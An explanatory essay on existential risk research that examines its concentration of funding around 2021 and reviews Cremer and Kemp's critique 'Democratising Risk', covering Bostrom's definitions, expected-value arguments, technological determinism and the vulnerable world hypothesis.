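# Funding concentration and diversity of thought in existential risk research

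## What is existential risk research, and who was paying for it in 2021?

Existential risk research is the study of dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its long-term potential. These dangers include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI), which has become one of the field's main subjects. The field is about twenty-five years old and still small. In 2021 most of its researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money came from people who had grown rich in the technology industry.

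Since 2021, some existential risk researchers have argued that their field depends on too few donors and too few ideas. The field's funding and ideas developed together. The best-known version of the argument is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer of the University of Oxford and Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge. They objected to the field's reliance on one cluster of moral and technical assumptions, which they named the techno-utopian approach, and noted that billionaires and millionaires supplied a disproportionate share of its support. Cremer announced the paper in an online post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), where she made the more serious charge that senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely out of fear of offending funders. ("EA" is effective altruism, the movement from which much of the field's staff and money has come.)

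### What counts as an existential risk

Scientists worried about human extinction long before the subject had a name. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned that soot from burning cities could block out sunlight after a nuclear war. Such work addressed one danger at a time. In their history of the field, which opens Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard and Emile Torres date its beginning as a unified subject to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that treated all these dangers as a single class.

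In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. A car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

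The second half of that definition matters a great deal for the later dispute. The definition covers extinction, and Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs". It also covers "crunches", in which people live on but never develop into "posthumans", beings with capacities far beyond present human ones; "shrieks", in which posthumans arrive but realise only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable; and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value. A comfortable world that permanently stopped developing technology could therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable risks instead, because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

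A year later, Bostrom argued for ranking these dangers above nearly everything else. His paper "Astronomical Waste" starts from the enormous number of people who might live if humanity settled other star systems. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay in settlement would prevent only some. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, repeats the paper's calculation that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. This follows if the usable future lasts more than a billion years, since one hundredth of that is more than 10 million. Anyone who accepts the premises should care far more about whether humanity reaches that future than about when. The premises are more open to dispute than the arithmetic, because they require counting people who may never exist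 as heavily as people alive today.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argued to policy readers that, on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up). It also revised the definition of existential risk around humanity's potential for "desirable" development, and said a catastrophe would prevent "technological maturity", which is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Other writers have since used looser definitions. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves open what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp counted a combined 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021.

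### Effective altruism and the turn to AI

Bostrom was at Yale when *Existential risks* (2002) appeared, according to Oxford's archive record for the paper, and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The early circle around the subject consisted largely of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and enlarge human abilities. The power of advanced AI both attracted and frightened them. Bostrom's 2002 ranking of possible bangs, offered as a rough basis for discussion, still put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

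Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, changed the field's size and, to a large extent, its priorities. It drew on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim on our help as someone drowning in front of us. Ord decided on this basis to give away a large part of his salary, and co-founded Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who wanted to do the same. The movement first focused on tropical diseases and global poverty. Some members then asked whether distance in time should matter any more than distance in space.

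Their answer became longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, which Nick Beckstead set out in a 2013 doctoral thesis. The reasoning has three steps: future people count as much as present ones, there could be vastly more of them, and we can do something now to improve their prospects, most obviously by making sure they exist. Sagan had estimated that 500 trillion people could be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. Strong longtermism holds that in some choices the far-future effects matter most. A person can accept the weaker view without the stronger one, or reject both and still want to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

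The movement also brought a rule for choosing among causes by how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. Beard and Torres credit the rule to the Open Philanthropy Project, which became the field's largest grantmaker, and use it to explain the turn to AI. In their account, many effective altruists favoured work on AI, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, but because it looked tractable and few people were working on it, especially compared with nuclear security or climate change. A funder who applied the rule in good faith would have ended up with a portfolio tilted towards AI. The tilt alone is therefore weak evidence that money distorted the field, although the rule itself came from a funder.

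By 2020 the ranking of risks had changed. In *The Precipice*, the field's most widely read general book of those years, Ord named AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next century, though he conceded that the case for AI risk was more speculative than the case for any other major risk in the book.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp worked, was founded in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Beard and Torres consider the inflow of resources perhaps effective altruism's most significant contribution to the field. They also thought that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions, although they offered no survey to back the estimate. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer 2023) calls the field "funded,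 populated, and driven by EAs". But the field of 2021 was more mixed than its founding papers. The anthology's editors describe a newer wave of researchers, arriving since the late 2010s, many of whom have no interest in transhumanism or are openly hostile to it.

### How the money reached a researcher

Money for this work could pass through as many as four parties before it paid anyone's salary, and different people made the funding decision at each stage.

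Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna gave mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. It supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker they founded with Holden Karnofsky (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The donors decided how much to give and whose judgement to trust with it, while Open Philanthropy's professional staff chose the causes, studied applicants and decided on particular grants. The staff's views on AI or the far future could therefore matter more to an applicant than the donors' own.

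Some money also passed through a regranting fund, which collects donations and distributes them. The best-known example was EA Funds, which MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes as a way for individuals to donate to curated pools of charities. Donors picked the pool and the fund's managers picked the recipients, so this widened the set of people giving much more than the set of people deciding where the money went.

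An institute's directors and senior researchers decided what funding to seek, whom to hire and which projects to support, subject to the rules of any host university. Individual researchers chose their questions and methods within those limits. A lot of money skipped a stage, because donors could give directly to institutes and funds could pay researchers directly.

Very few of these decisions went through anything like a public research council. In the discussion under Cremer's post, one grantmaker wrote of "any funding decisions that I make", and a researcher pointed out that most of the big funding bodies were private foundations, which outsiders could not easily break up. The researcher added that academics in the field could also apply for government research money. That route was open in principle to Cremer and Kemp's colleagues at Oxford and Cambridge, but much less so to people working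 alone or at small nonprofits.

### The figures for 2021

The most convenient summary of funding in this period is a footnote by Cremer and Kemp. They searched Open Philanthropy's public database on 1 December 2021, added up its grants in three areas, and listed the totals with other large gifts they knew of.

| Source of money | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Potential risks from AI | $196 million |
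| Open Philanthropy | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $99 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Other projects on global catastrophic risks | over $37 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | over $14 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, with others or alone | AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute | $25 million programme |
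| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |

Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supported the $25 million programme; the footnote does not give the amount. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had also given money to the Future of Humanity Institute and sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who made a fortune from Skype, co-founded that centre. Cremer and Kemp drew attention to the advisory seats because some funders held positions in the field as well as giving it money.

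The list came with two warnings. It was meant to indicate where resources came from, not to be complete, and not all of the AI grants had to do with existential risk. The second warning is substantial. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, studies what new technologies mean for national security, and much of its work makes sense without longtermism. If Open Philanthropy classified its grant to the center as AI, that grant alone made up more than a quarter of the $196 million.

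The figures are running totals over several years, so they do not show what anyone spent in 2021. The grants to named institutes may already be included in the totals by area, so adding every row together could count some dollars twice. The three area totals come to about $332 million, of which AI accounts for 59 per cent. The footnote does not give the institutes' full budgets, including any money from universities and governments, so readers cannot work out what share of the field's income these sums represent.

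Even so, private donors gave very unequal amounts. Open Philanthropy's AI total was almost eight times that of the programme Buterin supported and nearly twenty times Musk's founding gift. A grantmaker that large could decide whether a new institute opened, as Open Philanthropy did in Washington. These figures predate the money that briefly came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, before it collapsed that November. The book version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, reprints the 2021 sums without updating them.

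### Critics on the payroll

Cremer was affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the footnote partly lists their own employers' funders. Unlike critics who think the whole subject is a distraction, Cremer and Kemp welcomed the growing academic attention to human extinction as "commendable and overdue" and treated the case for studying it as already made. In her post, Cremer described them both as early-career researchers within the community and said they personally agreed with some facets of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism.

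Their position gave them first-hand knowledge of how colleagues talked about funders, which an outsider could hardly have got. They knew no more about the field's finances than anyone else with access to the grants database. Their position also meant they had something to lose. Cremer later wrote that by 2021 the two had come to think much of the field's methodology "made no sense", and that they hoped criticism would make room for alternatives. The definitions they set out to criticise began with Bostrom, who directed Cremer's institute.

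## What does "Democratising Risk" say is wrong with the field's main framework?

Cremer and Kemp make two independent complaints about the framework. They think Bostrom and his successors built a particular idea of a good future into the definition of existential risk, so researchers who adopt the definition also adopt that ideal. They also think the field's methods for assessing risk are crude compared with those used in climate science and disaster planning. The complaint about values is better known, but the one about methods is more directly relevant to AI.

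### A definition with a destination

"Democratising Risk" calls the framework the techno-utopian approach and says it rests on three views. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in exploring forms of life beyond the human, such as modified people, cyborgs, androids or minds running on computers, which might live far longer and better than we do. Total utilitarianism holds that we should make the total amount of well-being as large as possible, wherever and whenever it occurs, so creating a happy person adds to the total, as does making an existing person happier. Strong longtermism holds that in some choices the effects on the far future matter most.

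In Cremer and Kemp's account, the pillars together yield an overwhelming obligation to reach a technologically advanced future, if need be through "exceptional actions". Transhumanism introduces the possibility of beings whose lives are worth more than ours, total utilitarianism makes it a duty to bring about as many of them as possible, and strong longtermism lets that duty outrank the claims of people now alive. A transhumanist who cared only about living people would reach quite different conclusions, as would a total utilitarian who expected humanity to stay on Earth.

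Bostrom's 2013 list of catastrophes includes "plateauing" before technological maturity. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technical progress, that would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this unintuitive.

Total utilitarianism makes a long, contented plateau almost as bad as extinction, so a defender of Bostrom would gain little by answering that two outcomes can share a category without being equally bad. Cremer and Kemp cite one estimate that 10¹⁶ future lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros) are possible if humanity stays on Earth. Bostrom's 2013 figure for a civilisation that settles space and runs minds on computers works out at about 10⁵² lives. The plateau would realise one part in 10³⁶ of that potential, and extinction would realise none.

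Some people who read drafts of "Democratising Risk" told Cremer and Kemp that no techno-utopian approach exists, or that if it does it is not dominant. Cremer and Kemp answer that they are describing an ideal type, a simplified model that no single thinker need match, just as we speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ. They say each criticism applies to a publication only to the extent that the publication relies on the element being criticised. In the discussion under Cremer's post, one commenter agreed that most authors in the field seem to endorse versions of these beliefs but thought that most modern work on longtermism does not rely on them. Cremer thought that longtermism need not be techno-utopian in theory but mostly is in practice. Neither had counted how much of the work relies on these beliefs. Citations to Bostrom's papers show that people read him, but a citation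 can be a criticism or a courtesy. Settling the matter would take a study of which conclusions actually need which assumptions.

Another commenter, who makes grant recommendations, argued that someone can reject transhumanism and heavily discount future generations, yet for many practical purposes still make the same decisions as a techno-utopian. This seems to me the harder problem for the paper. Suppose this person wants 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and values future generations at only 1 per cent of the present one. At 80 years a life, that future holds 10 trillion people, who would still count for as much as 100 billion people today, more than twelve times the world's population.

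The example works well for deciding whether to prevent extinction, but much less well for deciding how. The person in the example loses nothing if humanity gives up advanced AI for good, whereas on Bostrom's definition a permanent halt to technology may itself be an existential catastrophe. Any distortion from the techno-utopian pillars should therefore show up in the choice between building a dangerous technology carefully and not building it.

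### Three ways to define the loss

Later writers dropped Bostrom's reference to technological maturity from their definitions. Cremer and Kemp list his 2013 definition alongside Ord's, which refers only to humanity's long-term potential, and a more mathematical one by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, which defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In all three, the tragedy is the loss of future value, not the suffering or death of the people the catastrophe kills.

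Ord's definition looks neutral, and he had a plan to keep it neutral. Humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level, which he calls existential security, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't know we have reached security until we know which outcomes count as catastrophes, and on Ord's definition that depends on a potential we have not yet discussed. They concede it is reasonable to reply that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove a great many plausibly good options at once. That reply covers extinction and perhaps a few other horrors, but not dystopias, because nobody can recognise a dystopia without some view of what a good society is.

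Cremer and Kemp also doubt that Ord stays neutral. The last chapter of *The Precipice* admires the prospect of expansion into space, and the book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that it is unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality must find a future without industry abhorrent. One commenter on Cremer's post replied that a future in which 48.6 per cent of infants and children die is abhorrent. Another answered that this depends on one's moral code, which was Cremer and Kemp's point. I partly agree with the first commenter. Children's deaths are bad under nearly every moral code, so a person can dread a permanent collapse without any interest in posthumans or galaxies. The charge of hidden techno-utopianism is stronger against the view that stagnation at a comfortable level would be a catastrophe, because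 that future would not involve such suffering.

Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition to its successors in one respect, because readers who can see an author's values can allow for them. Abstract words like "value" and "potential" in later definitions may carry the same values without the author or reader noticing. They are also too vague to measure with. Two careful analysts could disagree about how much potential humanity must lose, how sure we must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable an event must be before it counts as an existential risk, and so produce different lists.

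Their remedy is to divide the subject into four:

- Extinction ethics asks how bad, or good, human extinction would be, and why.
- Existential ethics compares different forms of society and different futures.
- The study of catastrophic risks asks what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- The study of extinction risks asks what makes human extinction more likely, global catastrophes included.

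The two ethical inquiries belong mainly to philosophy, but scientists can study the other two without waiting for philosophers to finish. People who agree that extinction would be terrible disagree about why. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because people who might have been born never would be. An epidemiologist doesn't have to take a side in this disagreement to estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone.

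Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also includes futures in which people survive. Separate figures for extinction and for other existential catastrophes would prevent this confusion. Dividing a budget between preventing extinction and preventing a permanent tyranny would still take a judgement about values, and Cremer and Kemp accept that some questions will need both kinds of inquiry. The commenter who makes grant recommendations liked the more precise terms but doubted that they would change many decisions, because people disagree more about how the world will unfold than about what to call the result.

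The 2024 version changes this part of the paper more than any other, though only slightly. Cremer and Kemp widen existential ethics to include how societies should be structured now, whereas the original wording leaned towards comparing futures. They also suggest, now in the main text rather than a footnote, starting with a list of dystopias that most theories of value would reject and leaving a shared idea of human potential for later. This suggestion is close to the reply they had granted to Ord.

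### Whose future is it?

Cremer and Kemp write that the techno-utopian approach "is not representative of what most humans alive now believe". They cite a survey, published by David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2014, in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a subset of consequentialists, so their share must be smaller. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was in the early thirties.

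Neither figure measures what the public thinks. Philosophers are not representative of the public, and Cremer and Kemp themselves say that philosophers have no consensus on moral theory, so a share below a quarter does not show that consequentialism is unusually unpopular. The transhumanist survey describes the members of an association, and views held by young men can also be popular with other people. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knew how many people in the wider population would accept some or all of the premises of transhumanism.

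Two studies that Cremer and Kemp mention more briefly are more relevant to the question. Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that people's support for adding new people to the world varied with the context. Stefan Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber found some overlap between lay people's judgements about extinction and the arguments of experts in the field, though it depended heavily on how the question was framed. These results do not support an unqualified claim about what most people believe. Elsewhere, Cremer and Kemp say only that the combination of all three pillars is "likely a rare view". That is easier to defend, because people who hold all three beliefs cannot outnumber those who hold the least popular one.

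Cremer and Kemp argue that when nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is risky for a field that speaks for all of humanity to rely on one that few people share. An unpopular theory may still be true, and they do not claim otherwise. Some philosophers deal with moral uncertainty by weighting each theory by how likely it is to be correct and adding up the results. Cremer and Kemp welcome this work but note that total utilitarianism tends to dominate the sum once the future population is large, because it attaches such enormous stakes to that population. The method can therefore leave the decision almost entirely to total utilitarianism, even though it was meant to take many theories into account.

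"Democratising Risk" anticipates the reply that scholars only explore ideas and govern nobody. It points out that by 2021 the UN secretary-general had mentioned existential risks in a report on the organisation's future, Prime Minister Boris Johnson had cited Ord, and a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was passing the advice of prominent existential risk scholars to the British government. These examples show access to policymakers, but they don't show that any government acted for techno-utopian reasons, and ministers can want better pandemic planning for ordinary reasons.

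### How one question favours AI

"Democratising Risk" criticises the way researchers often assess hazards, by asking whether each one could kill everyone. To answer, they look for what Cremer and Kemp call a kill mechanism, a path from the hazard to the last human death. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that searches for a single fatal hazard "will end up writing science fiction". There is plenty of data about how climate change affects heat, crops and sea levels, and an analyst who adds up the predicted damage may well conclude that somebody would survive. In 2021 there was far less data about advanced AI, so it was harder to rule out a story in which it kills everyone. AI therefore stays on the list of existential risks while climate change drops off, partly because of what we know about each and not only how dangerous each is.

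Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much a process or event raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, given the world's current weaknesses, and by what plausible routes. Climate scientists already take roughly this approach. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change breaks risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability to it, and the risks that come from responding to it. Cremer and Kemp think most books on existential risk cover only the hazard.

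The clearest example in "Democratising Risk" is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Taken alone, the scheme does not look like a threat to civilisation. But if a volcanic eruption, a solar flare or a nuclear war stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming that the particles had been masking would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster. Someone who examined each hazard separately, asking only whether it would kill everyone, would miss this combination.

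Ord had gone some way towards this with what he calls risk factors, catastrophes that make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. He still gave priority to direct risks and ranked AI highest among them. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anybody understands societies well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors. They also criticise his estimate for AI because it drew on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they think was poorly suited to the purpose.

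Cremer and Kemp's criticism is a stronger objection to treating AI as a single hazard than to giving AI a high priority. A shortage of data is a reason to be unsure about a danger, not to think it small, and a researcher could sensibly spend more on the hazard about which less is known. A more complex assessment also needn't lower AI's priority. The commenter with experience of grants accepted that the line between direct and indirect risk is crude, and used AI as an example. One system might develop a superweapon, or an economy of automated systems might gradually drift away from what people collectively want. That drift is the kind of slow, interacting cause that Cremer and Kemp want the field to study.

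### Build it safely, or don't build it

If new technologies create most of the danger, an obvious response is to stop developing the worst of them. Cremer and Kemp ask why existential risk researchers so rarely proposed this for AI. *The Precipice* recommended research into aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts on human values, over moratoria, citizen surveys or transparency measures. A 2021 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, co-written by Ord, made similar recommendations to British policymakers.

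"Democratising Risk" traces the field's reluctance to try to stop technologies to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a more or less fixed path whatever people decide. A strong version is Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless development stops altogether, humanity will in the long run obtain every important basic capability. Others hold that military and economic competition selects for certain inventions, so a technology that offers a large strategic advantage will almost certainly appear. The mildest version is that campaigning against a technology is a poor use of limited resources. All of these views imply that it isn't worth spending much effort on stopping technologies.

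The field's usual alternative is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could tell, years or decades before a technology exists, whether it will prove dangerous. They also ask why finely adjusting the speed of many connected technologies worldwide should be easier than a ban.

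"Democratising Risk" uses historical cases to argue against technological determinism. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. Early industrial water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but steam replaced them, according to the account the paper follows, because owners could put the engines in cities full of desperate workers. These cases show that people sometimes abandon a technology and that the best machine does not always win. They give less guidance on whether people could abandon AI, which promises large profits to many firms in many countries. The commenter who makes grants took determinism less seriously after reading the paper, but still thought advanced AI would be hard to stop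 because of economic pressure, research scattered across the world, and the lack of expert agreement that slowing down would be good.

Some of Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is in a footnote on biology. They say existential risk researchers often favoured halting or delaying dangerous biological research, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but seldom proposed the same for AI. The researchers may have thought bans more feasible in biology, though Cremer and Kemp had not seen a convincing argument for that. Or they may have wanted AI more, since it is central to the techno-utopian future and enhanced viruses are not. The commenter's list of obstacles gives the feasibility explanation more support than Cremer and Kemp allow, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, and both may be true of the same person. Another commenter disputed the facts, saying that proposals to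 stop or regulate AI came up regularly in the community, and a reader then asked whether any of them were public.

The paper also drew its sharpest criticism over differential development. Rubi, a commenter on Cremer's post, complained that the paper often asserted its case against the techno-utopian approach with a citation or two instead of arguing it. Rubi also asked how more than twenty reviewers, half of them chosen as likely sceptics, could have failed to supply a single argument for differential development. Cremer replied that such arguments exist, but the paper's point was that little peer-reviewed work supports the idea as a cornerstone of policy. She added that nobody asks the field's orthodox papers to answer every possible objection. Rubi answered that addressing any of the obvious objections would have been enough.

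Rubi has the stronger argument here, because the case the paper leaves out is easy to state. A ban on AI works only if every capable country keeps to it, and each has economic and military reasons to cheat, whereas a protective technology can help even if only one country or laboratory develops it. Another commenter in the thread made the first half of this argument, and added that doubts about global coordination are why people treat AI progress as inevitable and look for other solutions. Cremer and Kemp might have had a good reply, but because they don't address the argument, readers can't judge whether bans really are simpler. They even ask why humanity could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without the whole range of dangerous inventions, which would itself be differential technological development.

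Cremer's broader defence was that the paper should be read like a research agenda, because it lists unanswered questions across a whole framework, and that a narrower paper would no longer have been a critique of the framework. This defence fits many passages, where the authors say only that something is "unclear" or that they have seen no convincing analysis. It fits the introduction less well. There, "Democratising Risk" calls the approach too unrepresentative, methodologically flawed and risky to rely on, and readers could reasonably expect to see the other side's case before such a verdict.

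### A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point

Cremer and Kemp also object to the way the field multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous values. Their main example is a calculation by Bostrom, though the numbers are slightly wrong both in his original and in their paper.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that ran minds on computers could produce at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. He then asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, assuming only a 1 per cent chance that the estimate was right.

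- The expected number of future lives is 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰.
- The reduction in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
- The expected gain is 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom gave the answer as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give a figure ten billion times larger. Cremer and Kemp quote his answer without checking it. They also describe the 10⁵⁴ as people when Bostrom meant years of life, which inflates the population a hundredfold, and they cite the passage to his 2002 paper. The anthology version keeps the same unit and citation.

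Bostrom's slip weakens his own case, and correcting any of these errors leaves his conclusion unchanged. I think this is the most revealing thing about the calculation, because in ordinary cost-benefit analysis a mistake by a factor of ten billion would change the decision. Large changes in the estimate of future lives don't alter the conclusion either. According to Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the total at no fewer than 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ with digital persons included. The larger figure makes the expected gain a million times bigger. The smaller one, with the same 1 per cent and the same reduction in risk, still gives 10 trillion lives.

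The calculation cannot show whether a particular project lowers existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ or raises it by the same amount, and no experiment could detect either change. Cremer and Kemp stress that expected value is least reliable when probabilities are low and very uncertain, as they are here, and that putting numbers on private guesses makes them look scientific. They connect the problem to two puzzles in decision theory, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. Fanaticism is the more general problem that a theory which lets a big enough prize outweigh any improbability will lead people to pursue very improbable prizes. Cremer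 and Kemp suggest setting a pragmatic threshold, perhaps a minimum probability or a test of plausibility, for what the field gives its attention to.

John Halstead, whose document on climate change they had criticised, thought all this unfair. He wrote in a comment on Cremer's post that Bostrom and others sympathetic to the approach had been the first to raise these puzzles in the academic literature, and that the alternatives have problems just as bad. For example, ignoring probabilities below some minimum would seem to rule out voting, since in most American states one vote has less than a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Someone replied that a person who objects to acting on such small odds might rationally stay at home. Halstead's example shows that a threshold needs careful placing, but one in 10 million is ten trillion times (10¹³) larger than the 10⁻²⁰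 in Bostrom's example, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold between them. The chance of deciding an election can also be estimated from vote counts, whereas the 10⁻²⁰ is not based on any evidence.

Several scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp, who call the reply a sidestep, that none of this matters for AI because the chance of disaster this century is high enough to justify action without counting astronomical numbers of future lives. It is a sidestep, but the case for AI safety does not need strong longtermism if the danger is several per cent within a lifetime, because even people who care only about their own children would have reason to act. The dispute is then about how that percentage was estimated, and the criticisms of Ord's estimate and of the single-hazard question bear on that much more than Pascal's wizard does.

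### When the cure is dangerous

Trying to reduce one danger can create another, which specialists call response risk. Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to this, although they do not compare it with any alternative. They point to past uses of emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Act became a basis for mass surveillance. The threat of sudden nuclear war was used to justify giving the president sole power to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. They argue that fear of extinction could be used to justify even more than fear of terrorism has.

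Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as a trap. Humanity must keep developing technology or suffer the existential catastrophe of stagnation, but the technology it develops may be so dangerous that only intense surveillance can contain it. Ord wrote that an end to technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". He is right over a long enough period, but Cremer and Kemp quote a best guess of at most 0.05 per cent per century for extinction from natural causes. At that rate, the average wait is 200,000 years. Ord puts the total existential risk for the coming century at one in six, so natural risks are low enough by comparison to leave a lot of time to pause and think.

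"Democratising Risk" takes its main example of a dangerous cure from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, secrecy would eventually fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and governments would end up seizing glass and raiding homes while cities burned.

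The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Leaving this condition would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom imagined wearable "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and officers who would watch the recordings and could send in police or drones.

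Cremer and Kemp wrote that Bostrom "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". A commenter on Cremer's post called this very uncharitable, saying that Bostrom was working out what would follow if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true and had discussed at length how surveillance could entrench despots. A commenter in another online discussion, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, made the same complaint, quoting Bostrom's statement that the strength of the reason for surveillance is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true".

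Cremer answered that what matters is who reads Bostrom's work and how they take it, not whether he is speculating or wants to install the system. Bostrom published in a policy journal, gave a TED talk that more than 2.5 million people have watched, and co-wrote a magazine article that ended by addressing anyone in a position to influence policing or global governance. Another commenter agreed with her, arguing that an author may write bold hypothetical philosophy or cautious advice for governments, but not both in the same text.

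The sentence in the paper misreports Bostrom's claim because it leaves out the "if". Bostrom called the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he wrote that his considerations needed further analysis before they could deliver "any definitive policy implications". Yet his article opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", where he writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls, in this case technologies that put mass destruction in anyone's hands, would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". An official in a hurry would read that box, but would also find milder measures there that Cremer and Kemp do not mention, such as background checks in some laboratories and tighter control of DNA synthesis. Cremer and Kemp offer no case of a government that took up the surveillance idea, so the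 danger they describe is a forecast.

Another problem with the example is that Bostrom's argument does not depend on posthumans, total utilitarianism or concern for the far future. It may be dangerous, but someone with conventional political views could make it. For this paper, Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below existential catastrophe. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He reasoned that even people highly suspicious of government would accept more surveillance if nothing else could prevent destruction on that scale.

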